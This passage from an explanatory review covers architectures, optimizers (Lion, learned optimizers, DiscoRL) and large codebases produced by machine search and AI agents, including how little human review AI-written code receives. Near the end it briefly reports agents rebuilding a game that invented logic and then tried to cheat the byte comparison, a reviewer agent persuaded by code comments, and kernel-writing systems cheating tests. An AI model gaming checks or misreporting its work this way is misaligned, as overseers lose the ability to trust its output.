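where each λ is the largest eigenvalue of an earlier node's weights, roughly the most that those weights can stretch their input. If each λ is 2, the limit for the fourth node is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as high.

Faster learning did not reliably lead to better final results. With full training, some randomly rewired cells beat the published originals for every method but one. The researchers also rewired the five published designs to be as wide and shallow as possible. All five improved on CIFAR-100 (100 image classes), but all five got worse on another image dataset, and four got worse on CIFAR-10. The wide, shallow shape is mostly a by-product of how the search scored its candidates, which inspecting a finished cell would not have revealed.

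### Architectures written by language models

A language model can write any architecture that fits in a program and add an explanation, whereas a DARTS search can only combine seven operations in a fixed frame. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that uses a language model in this way to design linear attention architectures.

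Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. Linear attention updates a fixed-size memory after each token, so the computation only doubles. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers. In each round, a language model received the code and results of earlier designs and notes from the research literature, then wrote a new version. Other programs trained it, fixed errors and analysed the results.

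Xu and colleagues ran 1,773 experiments on small networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. They retrained about 150 of these at 340 million weights, selected 105, and scaled five up to 1.3 billion. The best of the five scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet on average across 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. One of the five did worse than Mamba2, and all five trained more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory.

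The best design is fairly easy to describe. It sends data along several paths, some for nearby tokens and others for the longer context. For each path, the network calculates a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, that sets how much the path contributes. The gates are independent, so a path of each kind can have a gate of 0.9. In some of the other designs the gates have to add up to 1, so a gate of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all the other paths.

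### A score that includes elegance

ASI-ARCH's evaluator used an unusual score:

score = (gain in training loss + gain on benchmarks + judge's grade) / 3

Training loss measures how badly the network predicts its training text. The system converted both gains to a scale from 0 to 1 that flattens out as they grow. For the third part of the score, another language model graded each design from 1 to 10 on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. DeltaNet was fixed at 5 and a known improvement on it at 10, and the system rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. Raising a design's grade from 5 to 8 therefore added a third of 3/9, or about 0.11, to its score.

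Unlike most of the searches described so far, this one gave weight to legibility, which became more influential as the search went on. After about 900 experiments, further gains in performance hardly changed the first two parts of the score, so the judge's grade counted for more. That grade kept rising until the end.

A rising grade is weak evidence that people would find the designs clearer. The connection cost that made Clune and colleagues' evolved networks more modular was a physical quantity anyone could measure, whereas this grade is a model's judgment. The grade also rewards novelty, which can make a design harder to follow. Xu and colleagues didn't report a search without the grade or ask human readers to compare the designs, so the rise could equally mean that the search got better at producing designs the model grades highly.

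### Whether the stated reasons are right

ASI-ARCH instructed the model to write its code and then explain it. The model wrote this explanation before the network was trained, so it was a prediction about what would help. After training, another model compared the design with closely related ones and inferred what individual parts had contributed. Related designs can differ in several parts at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than disabling one part and retraining, as Wan and colleagues did. Without such tests, nobody knows how many of the gates and paths in the 105 designs have no effect.

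The best evidence that the system learned something true is that some of its conclusions also worked in other model families. It summarised what the 105 designs had in common as written rules, mostly about gating, routing data between paths and keeping training stable. It then used these rules to modify three other model families. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 percentage points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. However, Xu and colleagues report one selected variant per family, and selection alone could produce gains as small as the last two. GLA's gain is more convincing, though GLA already resembled DeltaNet more than the others did.

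A larger project, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026), recorded how often such predictions came true. It used sixteen AI researchers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had a background document of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as streaming algorithms or the filtering of noisy signals. A proposal had to state what should change, why that should help and which result would count against it. Two AI reviewers then checked the mathematics and the value of the idea before another agent wrote the code.

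The team completed 63 evaluations in 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues could compare 41 designs with their predecessors, and only 9 were better overall. Three differently organised versions of the team had success rates between 16 and 33 per cent. An argument can therefore be clear enough to pass review and still be wrong about whether a design will work. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, so the low success rate does not show that the team was incompetent.

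### Reading Context-First DeltaNet

The team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet, builds on Gated DeltaNet-2, which stores what it has read in a matrix and retrieves different information for different queries. The new design adds a second memory, a vector that contributes the same information to every query. For each token, the two memories jointly predict a value. The design corrects the vector first and then adjusts the matrix to fit the error that remains:

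remaining error = (1 − *c*²*β*/*κ*) × original error

Here *c*² sets the vector's weight, *β* is the average of a set of gates, and *κ* keeps the size of the corrections consistent. Liu and colleagues explain that this order gives shared information priority, so the matrix only has to learn what the vector doesn't cover.

The complete equations are published, so a reader can check how strong this priority is. The design keeps *c*² below 1/8 and *β* below 1, and the limits on its other settings keep *κ* above about 0.77. With these limits, the vector removes at most about 16 per cent of the error for a token. When training starts, *c*² is 1/128 and *κ* is 1, so it removes less than 1 per cent. Although the vector comes first, nearly all the error still reaches the matrix. Small corrections to the vector could still add up over a long text, because the design doesn't make the vector fade.

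The project's records also show where each part came from. One AI researcher added the vector, and later ones changed how the matrix stores information and rescaled the corrections. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved its predictions of text but weakened its reasoning and retrieval, so another AI researcher reversed the order. This reversal is the closest thing to a test of a single part. The paper's controlled comparisons removed features of the team, such as the researchers' backgrounds or private notes, so they show more about what helped the search than about what makes the design work.

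With 1.3 billion weights, Context-First DeltaNet had the best average in every category of test, though some margins were small. The evaluator's scores for the smaller version used in the search were too high because, to save time, its retrieval test supplied the first token of each answer and checked only the rest. On the simplest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the smaller version passed this test 98 per cent of the time. It succeeded only 1 per cent of the time when it had to produce the whole answer, compared with 19 per cent for Gated DeltaNet-2. The large version did not have this problem and scored 99.6 per cent. Although the researchers had the design's full equations, they needed a different test to find the gap.

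### Where the familiar parts came from

The simple core that Wan and colleagues found is limited evidence about search in general. People chose the seven DARTS operations because they had worked in earlier networks, and also decided how to stack the cells. A random architecture already had about an even chance of containing a residual link. Wan and colleagues doubt that this set of designs contains anything both good and truly new.

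Language models can choose from a wider range of designs, but they draw on published work. ASI-ARCH used about 150 notes from some 100 papers on linear attention. When Xu and colleagues had a model classify the origin of every design idea, it attributed 51.7 per cent to the literature, 38.2 per cent to earlier experiments and 10.1 per cent to the proposing model's own originality. Among the 105 selected designs, the share attributed to originality was 6.6 per cent. These figures are rough, since they depend on a model's judgement, and the system repeatedly gave the proposing model notes from the literature.

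When a proposal repeated earlier ones, the system's instructions suggested looking to thermodynamics, quantum theory or topology, but the selected designs relied mostly on gating and convolutions and rarely used anything inspired by physics. Familiar components may be better. They may also have an advantage in short training runs on small networks, as wide, shallow cells did in earlier searches.

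Experts can read these architectures largely because they already know the parts, just as physicists already knew the lasers and mirrors in the gravitational-wave detectors. The sixteen AI researchers were similarly limited, since they could redesign the memory but not the layers around it. Wan and colleagues suggest searching over sequences of basic mathematical operations to get away from existing designs. Such a search would have no ready-made residual links or gates to choose from, so people would have to recognise any such structure in the results.

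## Training algorithms discovered by machine

An architecture is of little use until a training algorithm has set its weights. After each batch of examples, the computer calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. The training algorithm, also called an optimizer, uses these gradients to adjust the weights. The simplest one multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 3 whose gradient is 2 becomes 2.8. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses rewards instead of errors and must also determine which actions earned them.

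Searches have produced two kinds of new training algorithm. The first is a formula of a few lines. The second is a neural network that takes in gradients or rewards and determines how to change the network being trained. Both kinds can train networks well, but people understand Lion, the best-known formula, much better than they understand the neural-network algorithms.

### The search that found Lion

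Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over short programs in which each statement applied one of about 45 mathematical functions and stored the result. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW, the standard human-designed optimizer. In each cycle it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. It then removed the oldest program. Starting from AdamW mattered because the best of two million random programs was far worse than AdamW.

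The search scored each program by using it to train a tiny network, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. Training a network for practical use can take more than 10,000 times as much computation. In many runs, the score kept rising after the programs had begun to get worse at training larger networks, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. The team therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and kept only those that beat a baseline each time. The search took about 3,000 chip-days.

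### Cleaning up the raw program

The program that became Lion had 21 statements, eight of which did not affect its output. One calculated the tangent of 1.457 and stored it in a variable that a later statement overwrote. Inert code also builds up in older genetic programming, but Chen and colleagues allowed it deliberately. Each mutation changed only one statement, so larger changes often required intermediate versions with statements that did nothing yet. By the end of a run, about 70 per cent of the statements in a program were inert. An automatic tool traced which statements the output depended on and deleted the rest, using almost no compute.

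People did the rest of the simplification. They deleted a statement that the tool had kept because it set one of the program's outputs. The next step always overwrote that value before using it, so the statement had no effect. They also removed two functions that adjusted the gradient, after finding that training went just as well without them. Three other statements squared a number *m*, took the square root and divided *m* by the result. Since *m*/√(*m*²) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, they replaced the three statements with a single "sign" function.

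The last simplification was less exact. Two statements together updated a running average of past gradients, keeping 0.9 × 1.109 ≈ 0.998 of its old value at each step. The team treated the constants as roughly 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99, and merged the statements into one. As a result, the influence of an old gradient halves in about 69 steps instead of about 390. This doesn't undermine the published results, which come from tests of the simplified formula, but it does make Lion partly a human design.

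For a weight *w* with gradient *g* and running average *m*, the final rule is

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (sign(*c*) + *λw*)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* sets the weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. Suppose *w* is 0.5, *m* is 0.2, *g* is −0.8, *η* is 0.0001 and *λ* is 1. Then *c* = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.1, and its sign is 1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0001 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.49985, and the new average is 0.198 − 0.008 = 0.19. The latest gradient alone would have pushed the weight up, but the average of earlier ones outweighed it. If *c* had been 0.001 instead of 0.1, the weight would have moved by exactly the same amount.

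A trained reader can predict much of Lion's behavior from these three lines. AdamW stores two running averages per weight and Lion stores one, so Lion needs less memory. One image model that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW fitted on 8 with Lion. Lion's steps are also larger, because each one has the full size *η*, so users have to lower the learning rate. For that same type of model, the team lowered the learning rate from 0.001 with AdamW to 0.0001 with Lion, and raised *λ* from 1 to 10 to keep the overall strength of the decay the same.

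The machine-discovered optimizer Lion raised an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent in one comparison. Language models of up to 7.5 billion weights trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a standard optimizer, but they did slightly better on average on other language tasks. Lion's advantage shrinks when each batch has fewer than 64 examples.

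### Why Lion works

Chen and colleagues suggested that the sign function adds noise, which helps a network perform better on new data. The network they trained with Lion fitted its training images less closely than the one they trained with AdamW, but it classified new images more accurately. It also lost less performance when they added random noise to its weights. These results fit their explanation, but Lion and AdamW differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign function. They had better evidence for using two different constants. When they used the same constant in both places, a smaller image model's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 78.2 per cent, below the 78.9 per cent it reached with AdamW.

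A different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues, proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimises the error while keeping every weight between −1/*λ* and 1/*λ*. At each step, the sign term in Lion's formula pushes a weight by *η*, and the decay pulls it towards zero by *ηλ* times its size. When that size exceeds 1/*λ*, the pull is stronger than the push, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. In one experiment with *λ* = 10, all the weights of an image network were within the limit of 0.1 after about 200 steps.

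Proving that Lion also minimises the error inside these limits was harder. The proof needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during training. The researchers found one by working backwards from inequalities they knew to be true, "with some guesswork". The result explains how to choose *λ*. If the best value for a weight is 1.5, Lion can reach it with *λ* = 0.5, which allows weights of up to 2, but not with *λ* = 1.5, which limits them to 0.67. In a test on an image network, the final training error began to rise only once *λ* passed a threshold.

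*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves the same convergence rate for Lion as for plain gradient descent on random batches, and *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) shows that this matches the best possible rate under standard assumptions. At this rate, guaranteeing a gradient half as large takes 16 times as many steps. Because plain gradient descent has the same rate, the rate can't explain why Lion often beats other optimizers.

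These guarantees also assume that the decay is too weak for the weights to reach their limits. Over a run of *T* steps, *ηλ* must be at most 1/(2*T*). Google's ImageNet run lasted roughly 90,000 steps, so the maximum would be about 0.0000056, but the team's value peaked at 0.001. Chen and Liu's account covers strong decay, but it doesn't show that the limits themselves make a network more accurate.

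The theory that explains Lion has also helped people understand other optimizers. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* applies it to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, and shows that Muon limits how much that matrix can stretch its input. *LionMuon* (2026) uses the theory to analyse an optimizer that alternates between Lion and Muon steps. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a separate evolutionary search also found an optimizer with sign-based updates, though this one kept some parts of AdamW. Its running averages put more weight on recent steps, which may suit only the 500-step training runs that the search used for scoring.

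Google uses Lion in production to train the model that predicts clicks on search adverts. It is unclear whether any leading lab trains its largest language models with an optimizer found by automated search.

### Taking learned optimizers apart

When the optimizer is itself a neural network, nobody can simplify it line by line. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) studied optimizers that were recurrent networks. At each step, the network received the gradient for one weight, updated an internal state carried over from the previous step, and output a change to that weight. The researchers trained a separate optimizer for each of four small tasks, the largest of which was training an 82,250-weight network to recognise handwritten digits. On all four, the learned optimizer had a lower average training error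 than three standard optimizers, each tuned by trying 2,500 settings.

The researchers first froze the optimizer's state, fed in a range of gradients and plotted the parameter update it made for each. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimizers' curves flattened out at both ends, which limited the effect of very large gradients, much like the gradient clipping that engineers add by hand.

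Their second tool was a search for fixed points, states in which the optimizer stays put as long as the gradient doesn't change. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, and the researchers could describe it as a set of separate running totals, each following

new *v* = *βv* + *αg*

This is momentum, a standard technique in which past gradients keep influencing the current step. If *β* is 0.9, a gradient retains about 35 per cent of its influence after ten steps. In most of the optimizers, only one or two of these totals mattered. In some cases, *β* exactly matched the best setting the researchers had found for ordinary momentum.

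Two of the optimizers had also learned a learning-rate schedule. Even with no gradient, their states drifted towards a fixed point, and the learning rate changed along the way. All four lowered the learning rate when gradients were large, as some standard optimizers do, but by a new mechanism. Large gradients pushed the state towards the ends of an S-shaped curve of fixed points, where the graph of parameter updates against gradients was less steep.

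The digit optimizer used different learning rates for different layers, although it had no information about which layer a weight belonged to. The researchers suspect that it relied on differences in gradient size, but they stress that they found only a correlation. They write that they lack "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They suggest building a compact optimizer from the parts they identified, which would be a good test of whether they found everything important.

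### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually train an agent to predict something as well as to act, and people decide what it should predict. A common choice is the total reward that will follow an action. DQN, a standard algorithm, moves each prediction towards the reward the agent has just received plus its prediction for the next situation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) used a search to find both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

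Google DeepMind's DiscoRL does this on a much larger scale. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work, which appeared in *Nature*. Each agent outputs extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, called the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets targets for the agent's future behaviour and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to move towards these targets. During discovery, many agents learn in different games at once, and the system calculates how to change the meta-network so that the agents would earn more reward. Afterwards the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents.

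The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other game collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those collections to the discovery set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks. It also worked for agents much larger than those in the search, and it improved as the team added more varied games. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores.

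Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's unnamed predictions contain information about important events in the moderately near future, such as large rewards, and about how undecided the agent will be over its next action. This finding doesn't explain how the meta-network turns that information into targets, nor does it define the predictions. If an agent trained with DQN predicts a reward of 10 and gets 2, the prediction was clearly wrong, but nobody can check DiscoRL's predictions this way without a definition.

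### Disco103 in unfamiliar conditions

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, so outsiders have been able to test it. Gaspard used it to train small agents on two control tasks and four Atari games, with five agents per task. The table shows their average scores (higher is better), along with those of agents trained with DQN and with an untrained meta-network:

| Task | Untrained meta-network | Disco103 | DQN |
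|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did barely better on Breakout than an untrained rule, even though the game was in its discovery set. But the test conditions were very different from those of the search. Gaspard's agents received the contents of the game console's memory instead of pictures, used a simpler type of network and trained for 4 million steps, while even the shortest training runs in the search lasted 20 million. The learning rate may also have been unsuitable. Any of these factors could have caused the failure, and inspecting the meta-network's weights wouldn't reveal which one did. The experiment is too small to show that Disco103 is weak in general.

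*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 in cooperative tasks, where conditions keep changing because an agent's partner is also learning. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed method, averaged 18.5 points with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In short navigation runs, however, the team's score was a misleading measure of Disco103's progress. The score rose by 1.07, but the agent trained with Disco103 did slightly worse than it had before training when the researchers paired it again with its untrained partner.

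Luo and Li attribute some of the problems to DiscoRL's extra predictions, which they say became almost uniform and therefore uninformative. They report an entropy, which measures how evenly spread the predictions are, of 8.485. The maximum for a single prediction over 600 options is about 6.4, so this diagnosis needs checking unless their figure combines several predictions.

### Formula or network

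Few studies compare the two forms directly. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between methods of discovering training algorithms, and none of the teams above reports how many hours it spent on explanation. Even so, the formula was clearly easier to explain. Once a tool and a few people had tidied Lion, anyone with the right training could follow it, and mathematicians could write proofs about it. Analyzing the learned optimizers required new tools and explained them only partly, although those networks were an easy case because each took in one gradient at a time, so a simple graph could show its response. DiscoRL's meta-network takes in actions, rewards and predictions together, and no single graph can show how it responds to all of them.

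A training algorithm written as a formula may not work well outside the search that found it. PowerSign and AddSign, two formulas from an earlier search, did worse than AdamW when Chen, Liang and colleagues tested them on ImageNet. DiscoRL, whose update rule is a neural network, transferred to games unlike those it came from. How widely an algorithm works probably depends less on its form than on the variety of tasks in the search and on checks like the larger tests that Lion had to pass.

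The form of the rule matters more when something goes wrong. For language models, the Google team changed Lion's constants from 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.98. They knew that lowering the second constant would shorten the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and they found that the change made training more stable. A user of Disco103 can change the agent's learning rate or train the meta-network further, but the rule itself has no constants with known meanings that the user could adjust.

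Designers can still build some known properties into a network. The update rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) is a frozen network for repeated games with two possible actions. The system runs it twice, with the actions' labels swapped the second time, and averages the results. The labels therefore can't affect what the agent learns, whatever the network's weights are.

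Researchers can sometimes turn a trained network into a formula. In one reinforcement learning study, they trained a network to supply one function of an algorithm, within a framework that already had theoretical guarantees. They then studied what the network had learned and wrote an explicit formula that also performed well. DiscoRL's meta-network, by contrast, supplies nearly the whole learning rule.

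## Large codebases written by AI agents

Lion's update rule is three lines long, so a trained person can read all of it. Commercial software can run to millions of lines, more than any one programmer reads. Teams can still work on it because someone understands each part. AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks with tools such as editors and compilers, can write short, sensibly named functions, but they write code faster than people can read it. A program they write may therefore be readable line by line and still contain large parts that nobody has ever understood.

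### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Microsoft, Meta and Google announced in 2025 that AI was generating roughly a third of their new code, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). These figures don't show how much of that code a person read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured both the writing and reading of code at a mid-sized software company that doesn't limit spending on its developers' AI tools.

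In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025 the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, and the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

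To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data are insufficient to determine whether AI caused it.

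Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 earlier pull requests, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none, a roughly ninefold increase. The number of lines without human review rose even more, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

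Some of the remaining review was probably careful. A person can read a change closely and approve it without commenting, and reviewers made about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written pull requests than on similar ones by the same developer. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention.

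The company's codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines over the period. Someone who read 500 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need about three years to read the additional 2.5 million. The original 4 million would have taken five years, so the code was too long for one reader well before agents arrived, but agents add the risk that nobody reads some parts of it.

### What a low revert rate leaves out

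Developers can revert a change that causes trouble by undoing it with another pull request. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They add that neither measure captures undetected defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

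A low revert rate is not evidence that anyone understands the code. Before reverting a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is easier than fixing the fault. These steps get harder when fewer people know the code, so a loss of understanding could lower the revert rate. People also have no reason to revert a change that works, even if it works in a way nobody can explain, as Thompson's tone circuit did.

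### Changing code that AI helped to write

A more direct test is to ask someone to change code they have never seen. Borg and colleagues ran such a test with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

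The second group took about as long whether or not AI had helped write the code they received. The quality of their own code didn't differ significantly either. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code harder to follow. They conclude that any benefit of AI assistance to later developers was small at most and very uncertain.

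This result is encouraging for code that a person writes with an assistant. The experiment took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, so a developer had worked on every feature in it. It also tested only one small addition to one application, which would be unlikely to reveal either of the two risks that Borg and colleagues name for future work: assistants may generate too much code, and developers may leave too much of the thinking to the assistants.

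METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written without help. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and the patches were meant to fix real problems in those projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Most of the patches had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

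Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a rate of 34 per cent, for example, would score 50 per cent. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated tests.

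Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Tests don't detect these faults, which make code harder to read. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can also reject valid patches, because their writers wanted to check one particular solution. METR looked for valid patches among those that had failed the tests, and found one for only 1 of 27 problems.

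The results don't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and improved on its predecessor in the study mainly in code quality. The human patches for these problems changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study also can't show how coherent a large system remains after thousands of such changes. But maintainers who read the patches did find faults that the tests had missed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, humans no longer read about a third of pull requests.

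### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Programmers traditionally got to know a codebase by writing it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic, tested how much of this learning remains when AI writes some of the code. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

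The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks and did worse on the quiz, averaging 50 per cent. Anthropic gives the other group's average as 67 per cent, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which would make that average 65 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned from fixing them.

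Screen recordings revealed large differences within the AI group:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
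| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Two people who had the assistant write their code and then asked questions got the highest average score, while four who had it write their code but asked no questions got 39 per cent. This suggests that having AI write the code matters less than what the programmer does next. But the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may be people who would have learned more anyway.

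The experiment lasted about an hour and involved one unfamiliar library. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require even less involvement, but they didn't test this. Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those the researchers linked to the rosters of two elite international contests.

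Companies' own records can't settle whether people learn when they work with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while usage data covers huge numbers of people but doesn't record whether they learn anything. For example, the data on 196,212 pull requests from He and colleagues includes no quiz like the one Shen and Tamkin used.

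### Rebuilding source code from finished games

AI can also make software more legible. A compiler discards most of what helps people read a program, including comments and variable names, because the processor doesn't need them. Decompilation means writing readable source code for a program that survives only in compiled form. Hobbyists do this with old video games to modify them or run them on new machines, and it used to take a team years per game.

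In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracks these projects, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, told visitors that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had become much better at following complex directions and writing natural code (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Encounter's complaint was about the community, where people with AI subscriptions were copying volunteers' unfinished projects and rushing out barely functional versions, and the site's progress counters had become "a hollow numbers game". The site took down its public index and stopped accepting new entries, but it still tracks existing projects (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

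TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress partly to better tools and five or six years of earlier work by volunteers. The other reason is that the results can be checked automatically. Matching decompilation aims for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game under the original compiler and settings. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without a person grading its work.

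Unlike a set of tests, a match covers every possible input. But a function that doesn't match may still be correct, because two different sequences of instructions can do the same job.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what happened without such a check. Heumann and several others used AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware) identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. During the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. The agents worked through about 80 per cent of the game, which started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was "extremely readable" but wrong. The agents had given functions the wrong inputs, invented some logic and left out other logic that they judged unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory lookups with a far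 slower method.

The reviewing agent had the original game to compare against, but it let many of these changes through. Heumann blames this partly on the team, which had never defined what counted as correct and had asked for modernised code. The other cause was that when an agent wrote a comment giving a reason for departing from the original, the reviewer tended to accept the reason instead of checking the game. One hobby project can't show how well the automated reviewers at He and colleagues' company work, but it shows that comments in the code can persuade an AI reviewer to accept a change.

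The team then added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents first tried to cheat it, just as some of the kernel-writing systems had cheated their tests. By October, the new source code contained 99 per cent of the game's functions, and 83 per cent matched the original byte for byte.

The same approach could help with the code agents are now writing. TechSpot notes that it works wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, as in a bank's overnight processing. An agent could rewrite a confusing part of a program more clearly, and an automatic comparison could confirm that the outputs had not changed. Any mistake in the old version would remain, but people would be more likely to notice it. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so someone still has to decide what it should do.

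### Whether the explanations are accurate

A byte-for-byte match confirms what the rebuilt code does, but not that its names and comments are accurate. If an agent names a player's ammunition counter "health", the bytes still match because the compiler discards the name. Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, wants a good match to look like something a developer of that period would plausibly have written (Willison, 2025), but comparing bytes cannot check this.

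Current models are good at working out what compiled programs do. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges built from private programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of them on one attempt, compared with 55.9 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are only indirect evidence of how well models explain programs, because an agent can solve a challenge without giving a person a correct account of the program.

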